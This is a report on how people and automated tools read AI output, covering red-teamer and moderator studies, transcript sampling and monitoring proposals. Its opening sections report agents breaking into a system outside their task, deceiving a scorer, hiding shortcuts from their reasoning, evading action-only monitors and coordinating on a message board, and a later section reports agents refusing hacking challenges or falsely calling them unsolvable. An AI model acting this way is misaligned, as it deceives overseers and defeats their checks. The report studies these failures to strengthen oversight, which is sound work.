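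Investigators could explain the Hugging Face attack largely because the agents wrote down what they were thinking. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI found that the agents were also very explicit about trying to deceive the scorer. People and automated monitors can't count on future models being so open.

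*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes how training can make a model's reasoning less honest. During one training run, Google accidentally applied its penalty for shortcuts to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated how much it had improved. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

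Reasoning may also become less useful without any such accident. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. It concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. According to Nolan, OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour.

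This affects some kinds of reading more than others. GPT-4o's flattery was in its answers, so testers could sense that something was wrong without seeing any reasoning. At Hugging Face, the agents' actions were enough to show that a break-in had happened. But investigators needed to know what the agents believed to learn that many agents already had the answers and were trying to fool a check that did not exist.

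## Interviews and surveys of the people who read harmful output

AI companies wrote most of the published accounts of their own failures, and the people who read harmful output for a living appear in them mainly as unnamed "testers" or "staff". Academic researchers have asked these readers directly how they judge the output, what happens to their findings and how the material affects them. The readers' answers support part of the case for human reading, but readers also describe companies that employ them and learn little from them.

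### Standards that change as people read

People often work out what counts as a failure only while they are reading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), by Shreya Shankar and colleagues, describes this happening with nine volunteers. The researchers advertised on Twitter and took the first nine people who had experience building products on language models. The volunteers evaluated GPT-3.5 on a harmless task, which was to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe them. They had up to 40 minutes each to use EvalGen, a program that suggested criteria, collected their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of individual outputs, and turned the criteria into automatic checks.

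Five of the nine volunteers changed their standards as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". They wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. One volunteer wondered whether the model should be allowed to turn the hashtag #Nike into the name Nike only after seeing it do so, and said "it's hard to know until you see it". Another, who had chosen criteria before grading anything, said "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first".

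The added criteria are good evidence that reading helps people notice new kinds of failure. The reinterpreted ones are harder to assess. Two volunteers at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to pass answers in which most of the names were proper nouns. They may have dropped an unrealistic rule, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. Someone who reads hundreds of fake reviews could similarly start to let the milder ones pass.

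Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, looked for the same drift in nutrition and maths teaching. Five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services each wrote criteria for three requests, first from the request alone and then after reading three models' answers. Their criteria changed too. The criteria also became more alike, because after reading the answers people tended to write about features the answers already contained.

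The experts drew most heavily on their professional knowledge before they had read any answers. For a question about breakfast, for example, dietitians set a minimum amount of protein and a limit on added sugar. Reading answers may therefore help people judge what a model wrote but distract them from what it left out. A developer could reduce this distraction by having experts write down what they expect before they read the answers and revise it afterwards.

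Experts also wrote new criteria in response to errors in the answers, and the other participants in response to gaps. The five language models in the study did neither. But they were models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from minimal instructions, so current models might do better.

Practice at grading does not always make people better at it. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds, but not necessarily more accurate. One evaluator rewarded length and apparent effort more than correct facts. The two studies of criteria drift show that reading output changes people's standards, but neither tested whether the revised criteria caught more real errors.

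### What experienced readers say they know

People who do this work every day describe more specialised skills. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 content workers (content moderators, data labellers and red teamers) and interviewed 22 between June and August 2023, and later held workshops with 14. Interviewees said they had learned to recognise coded language that spreads prejudice and had noticed that people behave differently online and at home. The red teamers described their investigations as intuitive and adaptive. One had read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there use language, then brought the material to the team to work through together.

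But the workers were describing their own abilities, and nobody tested whether they predicted failures better than colleagues who read less. One worker also warned that frequent exposure leaves people "hardened", which can cloud their judgement. If so, the most experienced readers may recognise a coded insult well but be worse at judging how badly it would upset someone else.

When readers leave, the company may also lose their knowledge. Most participants saw content work as an entry-level job. One interviewee, who saw no prospect of promotion, said the way to grow was to "get a new skill set and then leave this role". A company that treats reading as a temporary job will keep training new readers and losing experienced ones, even if it never automates the work.

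### Findings that managers did not want

Readers who stay may still be unable to change the product. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work at technology companies, universities and government projects. They recruited participants through social networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat, and by asking interviewees to recommend others. The interviewees were 26 years old on average, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming.

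Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem is expensive. An outsourced red teamer recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that they should let the blue team (the staff who defend the system) win to avoid trouble later.

Another outsourced red teamer got weather-forecasting software to invent disaster warnings. Leaders at first thought the more entertaining ones might work as social media promotion. The testers then found that they could pause the sensors connected to the AI, and that the defenders could not fix the underlying flaw. The leaders were furious and ordered the testers to stop.

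Ren and colleagues call this "organizational resistance". More reading would not have helped in the weather case, because the leaders seem to have understood the finding well enough to be angry about it. The company lacked the willingness or the means to act. Unlike the GPT-4o testers, who had only a vague feeling to report, these red teamers had a working attack.

"Organizational inertia" limits what red teams find. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for bugs where that training suggests they will be, and become less creative. A manager told another interviewee to avoid any attack already documented online, assuming that engineers would have fixed it. Understanding a model well can therefore narrow a search as well as guide it, which is a reason to include some people who do not know how the developers built the model.

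Compliance rules can narrow the search even further. One expert invited to test a government project's chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people divided up a similar list and discussed only their assigned keywords. Such a team could read a lot of output and learn only whether the model uses banned words. It would have no reason to report Marjorie's advice about four stars, because the advice contains no banned words. An engineer at an e-commerce company described the attitude behind this, saying that on safety compliance "we'll aim to be the second least".

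Some findings led to action. When users testing a psychological therapy app showed signs of distress, the team arranged for a human counsellor to speak to them.

Interviews like these are useful for learning how a finding gets blocked, since a memo about a successful test would hardly mention that the boss had told the red team to go easy. But interviews cannot show how often this happens. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, and participants may recommend colleagues who agree with them. The researchers did not hear from the managers in these stories, who might have had good reasons to stop a test. Most of the products were ordinary applications, so the leading AI developers may handle findings better or worse.

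### What reading costs red teamers

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red teaming carries a psychological risk that ordinary content moderation does not. Moderators look at material that someone else has made, while red teamers repeatedly play the malicious user, coax the model into producing harmful material and record it. The researchers call this "interactional labor" and think that taking an active part can cause lasting guilt and shame.

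Their paper contains no new data on red teamers, so its argument depends on comparisons with other groups. Studies of American veterans found more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in those who had killed someone, even after allowing for their exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have higher rates of depression and anxiety. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience, people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when they communicated with the learner only by text.

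The virtual experiment is the closest of these to red teaming, because nobody was hurt and everyone knew it. It makes some distress during a session plausible but does not show that the distress lasts. The evidence from veterans and slaughterhouse workers is a poor guide to whether distress from red teaming would last, because they actually killed.

Pendse and colleagues rely mainly on press accounts and on interviews by Zhang and colleagues for evidence about red teamers. Zhang and colleagues reported that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. But only seven of their interviewees did any red teaming, and six of the seven also moderated content or labelled data, so it is hard to say which part of the job caused their symptoms. The nine red teamers in the survey spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful content, while about 60% of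 all respondents spent 30 to 40.

The survey respondents rated their sleep at 3.5 out of 5 on average, between "fair" and "good", and reported that nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare, so the group as a whole was not in crisis. Those who worked longer without a break tended to sleep worse. The correlation was 0.43, which means unbroken hours would account for about 18% of the variation in sleep quality. The survey cannot show whether the long sessions caused the worse sleep.

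Workshop participants were least convinced by three of the problems the researchers listed, including moral injury (the distress of acting against one's own values). This is only weak evidence against Pendse and colleagues, because just one of the 14 participants described their role as testing AI. Most of Anthropic's reviewers in 2022 had also felt fine. Harm to red teamers is plausible and some people report it, but nobody has measured how common it is.

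### Measuring distress among moderators

Researchers have better data on content moderators. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. With 80% responding, this is one of the few studies in which unhappy people being more likely to volunteer is unlikely to have skewed the results much.

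The moderators completed the CORE-10, a ten-item questionnaire about the past week, scored out of 40. Scores of up to 10 are in the non-clinical range, and 25 or more indicates severe distress. The moderators averaged 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a study of the general population. Of the moderators, 24.4% had moderate to severe distress (the paper's abstract gives "over a quarter"), compared with about 17% of students in another study. A third scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression, though a questionnaire score is not a diagnosis.

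The researchers' earlier surveys had recruited moderators anonymously online and found moderate to severe distress in 34.6% of them. The figure at a single company may be lower because distressed people were more likely to answer the online surveys, but the groups also differed in other ways. The company's moderators were younger, more often male and mostly based in Asia, whereas Europeans were the largest group in the earlier research.

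Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10, a measure of psychological distress, than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and about 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. Spence and DeMarco describe a dose–response effect, in which more exposure goes with more distress, but nearly all of the increase came with daily exposure, since the other two groups differed very little.

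The measure of exposure also has a weakness. It was based on how often moderators said they saw content they found distressing, and someone who is already anxious or depressed may find more of it distressing. Because moderators were surveyed only once, the results cannot separate this effect from harm that the content caused. Even among the 46 moderators with daily exposure, 16 had distress scores in the healthy or low range.

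The study also had no control group of similar workers at the same company. That matters because 89 of the moderators had come from customer support, and half of them said their well-being had improved. The company offered moderators a more tailored support service, which might explain the improvement. Answering complaints from angry customers may also be worse for some people than reading hate speech.

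Researchers at the outsourcing company TaskUs reported a more reassuring result. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators whose work included highly graphic material. TaskUs screened applicants psychologically before hiring them and gave moderators paid time for resilience training. The researchers measured secondary traumatic stress, which comes from witnessing other people's trauma, on a scale from 10 to 50, where 22 or below counts as low.

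The average hardly changed, and the researchers found no significant increase. But only 131 of the 311 moderators completed a survey during their eleventh to sixteenth months in the job. The published averages make it possible to work out how the other 180 had been doing.

| Moderators | First 3 months | Months 5–10 | Months 11–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 with a third survey | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
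| 180 without one | 21.8 | 22.3 | unknown |

People who had no third survey were already slightly more stressed on average, and the final average leaves them out. Some may have quit because of the work, but others had joined too late to reach the third survey or chose not to answer. Among the 131, stress rose by about one point, a small change that could be due to chance. Burnout also rose slightly, although the abstract's wording suggests that it fell.

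All of these moderators had passed the screening and could attend the training, and the study had no comparison group without either. The results suggest that screened and supported moderators can do this work for about a year without a large average increase in trauma symptoms. They do not show whether the training was responsible, or what would happen to people hired without screening or support.

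Averages can also conceal severe cases. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas et al., 2024) describes a patient at a Barcelona hospital who had PTSD linked to moderation work. A Spanish court has also ruled that a moderator's mental illness was work-related. Other professions give a rough idea of how common such problems might be. *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* reports that a quarter of an American task force on internet crimes against children had high levels of self-reported secondary traumatic stress. Some people in that job also deal directly with victims or offenders, so the work may affect them more than reading alone would.

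Red teamers who read text from a model are even further from any real victim. Nobody has surveyed a large group of them with these questionnaires, so applying the moderators' figures to them would be a guess. The figures also don't apply to reading agents' transcripts, most of which are just tedious.

### Outsourced readers

Companies often hire outside firms for the most distressing reading. One of the Chinese engineers told Ren and colleagues that companies use "a massive, third-party team contracted solely for compliance review" because of the volume of AI output. Support may not extend to these workers. In the American-led survey, all respondents had access to professional help such as therapy, but more than three quarters of them were full-time employees. One interviewee in the same project said that well-being sessions "are not for vendors". Most of the Chinese red teamers reported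 no formal psychological support.

In the best-known case, TIME magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled passages about sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a detector that would keep such text away from ChatGPT's users. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. They told TIME that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. All four workers TIME interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

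Sama also moderated Facebook for Meta from Nairobi, and 185 former moderators went to court over their treatment. In December 2024 CNN reported medical evidence from the case, in which a psychiatrist had assessed 144 of the moderators and found severe PTSD in 81%. That is about 117 people, or at least 63% of all the claimants. A doctor's diagnosis is in one respect stronger evidence than a questionnaire score. But people who sue over psychological harm are much more likely to have suffered it than their colleagues are, so the figure is not an estimate for moderators in general.

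Contracts like these can leave the people who read harmful output with little influence over what the developer learns from it. Suppose a contractor labels Marjorie's monologue and notices the unrequested advice about four stars. The form has a box for "fake review" but no space for comments. The contractor has a quota to meet, doesn't know anyone at the developer, and may have signed a confidentiality agreement. The developer receives a correct label but not the contractor's most interesting observation, and the contractor will probably leave within a year or two.

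If an automated judge replaces that contractor, the developer's understanding may hardly change, because the observation never reached it. The contractor is spared the distressing material but may also lose the income. The developer loses much more when it replaces an employee who reads transcripts and talks to the people training the model. The number of people who read raw failures is therefore a poor guide to what a company knows, unless it is also clear whom those readers can tell.

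Low status can have the same effect inside a company. One interviewee described a government project with six junior red teamers and seventeen senior engineers defending the system, and another belonged to a red team of four part-time interns. One of the two women Ren and colleagues interviewed said that managers had gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women after men complained about its effects or left. This single account suggests that a company may respond to distress by giving the task to someone less likely to refuse it.

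### What the workers ask for

Most of the workers in these studies wanted better conditions rather than an end to the task. Those who spoke to Zhang and colleagues asked for honest job descriptions, tools they could adjust to their own sensitivities, and a career path. They also objected to measuring productivity by hours or volume, and wanted the severity of the material to count as well. One said they would be less likely to attend even a useful career event because it would cut into their assigned production hours. Workers in that position are also unlikely to spend an hour writing up something odd they have noticed.

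Some people who read harmful output welcomed automation that would reduce their exposure, while others wanted help with one part of the job. One red teamer liked using a prepared list of attacks because they could think "okay, I didn't come up with this", although they still had to read the answers. If other red teamers feel the same, automating the attacks might relieve some of the guilt that Pendse and colleagues worry about, and people would still read the answers.

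Few expected automation to replace them. One said that "no amount of automation" could do such nuanced work. They spoke in 2023, before the cuts at Meta and TikTok, and might be less confident now. In the later Chinese interviews, 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

Outsourced workers in Kenya have also asked mainly for safer and better-paid work. In 2023 former Sama workers petitioned the country's parliament to investigate their treatment and give outsourced technology workers legal protection, and more than 150 people who worked on AI and social media voted in Nairobi to form a union. But people who organise to improve a job, like people who answer a survey about it, mostly still care about the job or need it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably favours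 workers who stayed, and those who left might have preferred that nobody did the work at all.

Two of the workers' requests would also help a developer understand its models. The workshop participants complained that they rarely learned whether their work made a difference. From a reply, a red teamer would learn whether a reported weakness was real and whether the repair had worked. Bainbridge thought people need this kind of feedback to learn. One interviewee also wanted the people in charge to have first-hand experience of the work, because "unless you're actually in it, it is difficult to understand the gravity". A manager who spent a few hours reading would share only a little of the exposure, but would no longer depend entirely on a contractor's label or a red teamer's willingness to annoy the boss.

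## Ways to limit exposure and keep people reading

Content workers have asked for tools they can adjust to their own sensitivities. Researchers have built several, mostly for people who look at images, and tested whether the tools ease the work without causing mistakes. Red teams mainly read text, and such tools have helped less with text. A developer can also reduce exposure by giving part of the work to AI, as long as people still read enough to notice its mistakes.

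### Softening images and text

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested greyscale and blurred images with moderators during real work. They measured the moderators' mood before and after, along with the quality and speed of their reviews. Greyscale significantly improved the moderators' mood, but full blurring made the job difficult.

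In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) looked for a way to blur images that still let people classify them. They recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to sort images into categories such as sexual, violent or safe. Some saw a fixed blur, while others could remove it with a slider, by clicking on small areas, or by hovering the mouse over them. The table shows how each design changed accuracy and what share of people agreed that such work would leave them emotionally drained.

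| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel drained |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Strong blur, slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to reveal | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to reveal | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

Hovering to unblur images worked best. It did not reduce accuracy, and people who used it scored significantly lower on questions about exhaustion than those who saw no blur. Clicking revealed the same material but seemed to tire people more than no blur did, so a badly designed tool could make the work worse. However, each person saw only nine images, three of them harmless, and had to imagine doing the job every day. The designs also did not differ significantly on a general measure of good and bad feelings.

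Blur has no exact equivalent for text, because a reader has to understand a sentence to judge it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, tried to soften text by hiding the group that a hateful comment attacked and by replacing offensive phrases with milder ones written by GPT-4o. They divided 80 people in South Korea into four groups of 20 and gave everyone the same 100 news comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the comments unaltered, two each saw one kind of softening, and the last saw both but could click to reveal the original words.

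People who saw softened comments rated them as less hateful, but they felt just as bad afterwards. On a scale from −24 to +24, the average balance of good and bad feelings fell from 12.0 to 2.0 in the group with unaltered comments and from 10.4 to −0.3 in the group with the full tool. Fatigue also rose in every group, with no significant differences between groups. Still, three quarters of those who saw only the milder phrases said the phrases had protected their well-being. With 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

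Softening did not noticeably affect accuracy, which ranged from 75% to 80%. The groups that saw milder phrases found slightly more hateful comments, but this could be chance. They also took about 40% longer, so a team using the tool would need more staff hours.

Red teams have another reason to be careful with paraphrases, because the exact words can help explain a failure. If a model uses a slur only after the user does, a softened transcript could hide that pattern, even if it was good enough for judging whether the answer was abusive. Letting readers reveal the original text solves this only if they know when to check it.

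### Breaks, rotation and support

Measures aimed at the reader have also had mixed results. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) had 387 people with moderation experience judge 200 invented social media posts, with a 30-second break after every 20. During the breaks, some saw pictures of baby animals, some saw pictures of beautiful landscapes, and the rest saw no pictures. The pictures had little effect, and people who had moderated for longer reported worse experiences. Everyone had the same breaks, so the experiment cannot show whether the breaks themselves helped.

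Pleasant videos did reduce negative emotions in another experiment, where people labelled footage of car accidents. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute their different results to the medium, but together with the results on blurring, they give reason not to assume that protections for images will work for text. Zhang and colleagues list tools that mute audio, block faces or slow down videos, which obviously wouldn't help someone reading a chatbot's answer.

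The evidence for rotation, time limits and counselling is much weaker than companies' use of them might suggest. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reports that most large platforms now offer moderators mental health support and limit their exposure to the worst material. Pendse and colleagues propose safeguards for red teamers, adapted from those used by actors, mental health professionals, conflict photographers and content moderators, but do not test them. Zhang and colleagues found a link between long unbroken hours and poor sleep, which is a reason to try time limits but cannot show that shorter sessions would improve sleep.

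Rotating the reading among staff might protect them and help the developer learn. Five people who each read disturbing transcripts one day a week can cover as much as one person who reads them every workday. In Spence and DeMarco's survey of moderators, nearly all the additional distress came with daily exposure. If the exposure caused that distress, sharing the work could reduce total harm. Five people would also know what the failures look like, instead of one. But each would get much less practice than a full-time reader, so a developer might still want a few specialists.

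### Which tasks to give to AI

A developer could instead decide task by task what to automate. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI suggests attacks, flags possible failures and drafts reports. People choose which attacks to send, read the answers and decide what to submit. To test it, 71 students, most of them new to red teaming, attacked a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes with the AI's help and 12 minutes without it. About half used the AI first.

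The students' average success rate rose from 4.0% without AI to 14.2% with it. But the students themselves decided whether an attack had succeeded, usually after the AI had given its opinion, so part of the increase may reflect the AI's influence on their verdicts. They rated 43% of the exchanges as high or critical in severity with AI help and 14% without it.

The suggested attacks seem to have been the most useful part for learning. With them, the average student tried 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5, and 24 students said they found ideas they might not have thought of. The suggestions also narrowed the thinking of some students, six of whom described being drawn towards the AI's style. The class as a whole had already tried every kind of attack without help, so a large and varied red team might gain less from suggestions than an individual beginner would.

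The flags and drafts left students with less to think about. When the AI flagged a failure, students entered the same category as the AI 96% of the time. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". But the AI flagged 275 of 310 exchanges as failures, and the students counted only 51 as successful attacks. They must have rejected many of the flags, so the 96% figure is a poor measure of whether they agreed that the chatbot had failed.

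These results suggest that developers should automate writing attacks before they automate judging answers. People would no longer have to think up abuse, and they could record their own verdict before seeing the AI's, a practice supported by the experiments on automation bias. This would do little for someone who finds the answers more distressing than the attacks.

People also need to check what the attacking AI has been told to do. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 simulated attacks and found that details such as the length of the instructions and whether they included examples were associated with different success rates. The professionals whom Park, Barreto and colleagues interviewed were already thinking about this, and one described the job as being "to manage the red teaming agents". They also wanted to rerun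 a successful attack after a repair, which requires saving the whole exchange as well as the verdict.

### Reading before searching

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for combining human reading with automated search. The steps, proposed by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and other organisations, are to state the purpose, organise the transcripts, explore them, refine the question, build a scanner, validate it and then use the results. A scanner is any automated method of finding a pattern, from a keyword search to a language model with detailed instructions. Exploring includes reading some transcripts by hand, a step the paper says researchers are often tempted to rush or skip.

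Their own example shows why it matters to read transcripts before having a model classify them. They tested agents on 40 hacking challenges and got unexpectedly low scores. When they read some transcripts, they found agents that declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", then read more and found that agents also refused in other ways. After that, they had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal.

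On a labelled sample of 400, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether there was any refusal. But refusals are easier to recognise than most failures, and a researcher supplied the labels. While reviewing the results, the team noticed that some agents gave up by claiming a challenge was unsolvable, so they expanded the definition of an indirect refusal to include these cases. They then checked the revised scanner against the same labelled sample. A developer would need fresh transcripts to tell whether such a revision had helped or only fitted the cases already seen.

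Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps and runs from agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Readers can cover more transcripts by reading only the beginning and end of some, but they should read others in full. A scanner can have an "other" category for cases that do not fit, and it should quote the passage behind each label so that people can check it quickly.

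These methods direct people towards interesting material, but researchers also have to read what the scanner did not flag. This matters most for rare, dangerous actions, such as a coding agent deleting a database. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They recommend designing the search to minimise missed cases, because such events are rare enough that people can easily remove the false alarms.

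How much to read is less clear. UK AISI's short guide to the procedure, *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, recommends inspecting "at least a few samples" by hand. A few samples may be enough to learn what the transcripts look like, but they are far too few to find a rare failure. Dubois and colleagues list the right sample size for validating a scanner as an open question.

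### How many transcripts to read

Suppose a model fails in a share p of its outputs, and someone reads n of them at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

If 1% of outputs are failures, a reader needs to check 299 randomly chosen outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For a failure rate p, the number needed is roughly 3 ÷ p, so a failure that occurs in one output out of 1,000 requires about 3,000 readings. At a minute per output, reading takes about 5 hours for the 1% failure and 50 hours for the rarer one. Both estimates assume that the reader recognises the failure on sight.

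Estimating how many failures an automated judge missed takes more reading than finding one it missed. Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs and the judge flags 2,000. Staff read 200 flagged outputs and 300 unflagged ones, each set chosen at random.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Read | 200 | 300 |
| Failures found | 150 | 3 |
| Estimated failures in the whole group | 1,500 | 980 |
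| 95% range | about 1,400 to 1,600 | about 200 to 2,800 |

The judge has caught about 1,500 failures and missed about 980, so its recall is about 60%. But the estimate of missed failures is based on only three failures, so the recall could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 88%.

If staff spend all 500 readings on flagged outputs, they will learn very accurately that about 75% of the flags are right. They may then correct the reported failure rate from 2% to 1.5%, although the best estimate that includes missed failures is about 2.5%. However many flagged outputs they read, they will learn nothing about the other 98,000, so their results would look the same whether the judge had missed no failures or 10,000.

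A larger random sample narrows the range only slowly. If staff read 3,000 unflagged outputs and found 30 failures, the estimate would still be 980 missed failures, with a range of about 660 to 1,400. Even if they found no failures in 300 outputs, the judge could still have missed about 970.

A looser filter can help staff find examples to learn from. Suppose it selects 5,000 unflagged outputs that contain 900 of the 980 missed failures. Someone who reads 150 of them will find about 27 failures, compared with one or two in 150 unflagged outputs chosen at random. This is a good way to learn what kinds of harm the judge misses, but it doesn't show that the other 93,000 outputs are safe. Someone could read 150 of those, find no failures, and still have to allow for as many as 1,800.

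A developer can also limit exposure by having staff read fewer flagged outputs. Staff who read 200 flagged outputs see about 150 failures, while those who read 300 unflagged ones see about three, so the reading that matters most for detecting the judge's mistakes is also the least upsetting. Cutting the flagged sample from 200 to 50 would spare staff more than 110 harmful outputs. The estimate of 1,500 caught failures would then be uncertain by about 240 either way, which is still much less than the uncertainty about the failures the judge missed. Staff who want to learn how the model fails may need to read more than 50 flagged outputs, but they can choose them for variety.

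### Planted failures

Reading three hundred mostly harmless outputs is dull, and people miss rare targets. A developer can plant known failures among the outputs, as airports project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. The experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that this helps people find more of the real targets, at least those of the same type as the planted ones. Planting failures also lets the developer measure how many failures its readers overlook.

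Suppose staff hide 20 known failures among the 300 unflagged outputs, and the reader finds 14 of them as well as the three real ones. The reader is catching about 70% of failures, so the outputs contained an estimated 4.3 real failures. This raises the estimate of what the judge missed from 980 to 1,400. But 20 planted failures are too few to measure the detection rate precisely. It could be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which would put the estimate between about 1,100 and 2,100, even without the random error in the three real finds.

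The correction also assumes that real failures are as easy to spot as planted ones, but kinds that nobody planted may be harder to spot. It should help to vary the planted failures and include some that fit no existing category. Colleagues who did not write the judge's instructions might be the best people to invent these failures.

Planting failures in disturbing material means the reader has to see more of it. In this example the reader would see 23 failures instead of three. The developer could use milder examples, though a reader trained on those might not get better at noticing severe ones. Planting failures in an agent's transcript mostly takes up the reader's time, since an unauthorised command is rarely upsetting to read.

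The developer should also tell readers afterwards which planted failures they missed, as Becker and colleagues did, because these are among the few cases where somebody already knows the answer.

### Paying a thousand people to read

After the Hugging Face break-in, a more ambitious proposal circulated online for a new organisation that would pay people to read transcripts from AI training, safety tests and coding work. An automated filter, sensitive enough to raise many false alarms, would pick out anything suspicious, and people would look for dangerous or merely strange behaviour. The organisation could start with about 100 readers and grow to 1,000.

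The estimate of 1,000 comes from four assumptions. Training a leading model produces 10¹³ tokens a month, the filter flags one token in 1,000, a person can read 10⁶ tokens a month attentively, and software for exploring transcripts makes readers ten times faster:

readers = 10¹³ × (1 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (10⁶ × 10) = 1,000

None of these numbers is well established, and changing one of them can change the answer tenfold.

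| Change to the assumptions | Readers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Each person reads 160 hours a month at 250 words a minute | about 310 |
| The filter flags one token in 10,000 | 100 |
| The filter flags one token in 100 | 10,000 |
| The software does not make people faster | 10,000 |
| Readers need ten times as much text to understand a flagged passage | 10,000 |
| People read everything, with no filter | 1,000,000 |

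If two of the less favourable changes happened together, the organisation would need 100,000 readers. The assumption about attentive reading looks cautious, since one million tokens of ordinary prose takes only about 50 hours to read, but code and tool output could take much longer. The tenfold speed-up is harder to accept, because someone who covers ten million tokens in the time it takes to read one million will skip most of the text and rely on the software to choose what they read. That could be a sensible way to search, but it gives up much of the direct contact that the proposal is meant to restore.

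The filter may also be too strict for common failures. If a model took a forbidden shortcut in 1% of its runs, a filter that flagged one run in 1,000 could catch at most a tenth of those runs. Readers would still see the shortcut often enough to learn about it, but they couldn't use the flagged runs to measure how common it was.

Supporters of human reading say that people are needed to catch failures that automated monitors miss but any sensible person would recognise. If readers see only what a filter has flagged, they cannot find what it missed. Supporters have suggested adding some transcripts at random. This would help with common failures but hardly at all with very rare ones, especially since many transcripts are extremely long.

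The estimated cost is $5 million a month, or $5,000 per reader. Even under assumptions they consider pessimistic, supporters expect about 15 serious incidents to come to light each month, at roughly $330,000 per incident. Neither the number of incidents nor the share that readers would recognise comes from a trial. One critic cited an AI model's estimate that the true cost would be at least $2 million per incident, about six times as high.

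Privacy and secrecy may be bigger obstacles than money. Coding transcripts can contain customers' private information, and training transcripts reveal how a company makes its models. Supporters suggest removing sensitive details and giving each reader a short passage with a summary of the context, so that no one learns too much. But readers would then depend on someone else's summary to decide whether the passage was alarming. A note from one OpenAI agent to another might look like ordinary teamwork to a reader who didn't know that the agents were supposed to work alone.

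Another objection is that developers would fix the failures people noticed and end up with models whose failures were harder to notice. Supporters point out that any monitoring has this problem, and that a developer that does not look will miss the obvious failures too. They accept that the organisation probably could not stop a dangerous run, only warn the company. A warning might not have been enough at OpenAI in June 2026, when responders discovered the agents' message board and on-call staff let the run continue.

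The proposal could also recreate the problems of outsourced moderation. A thousand contractors might learn a lot about how models fail while the developer received only their labels. One suggested remedy is a cash bonus for each report, based on how serious an independent expert judges the failure to be. This would give contractors a reason to describe what they saw, but it could discourage them from reporting small oddities, such as unrequested advice about star ratings. To benefit from what the contractors learn, the developer would need to let some of them talk to the people who train its models.

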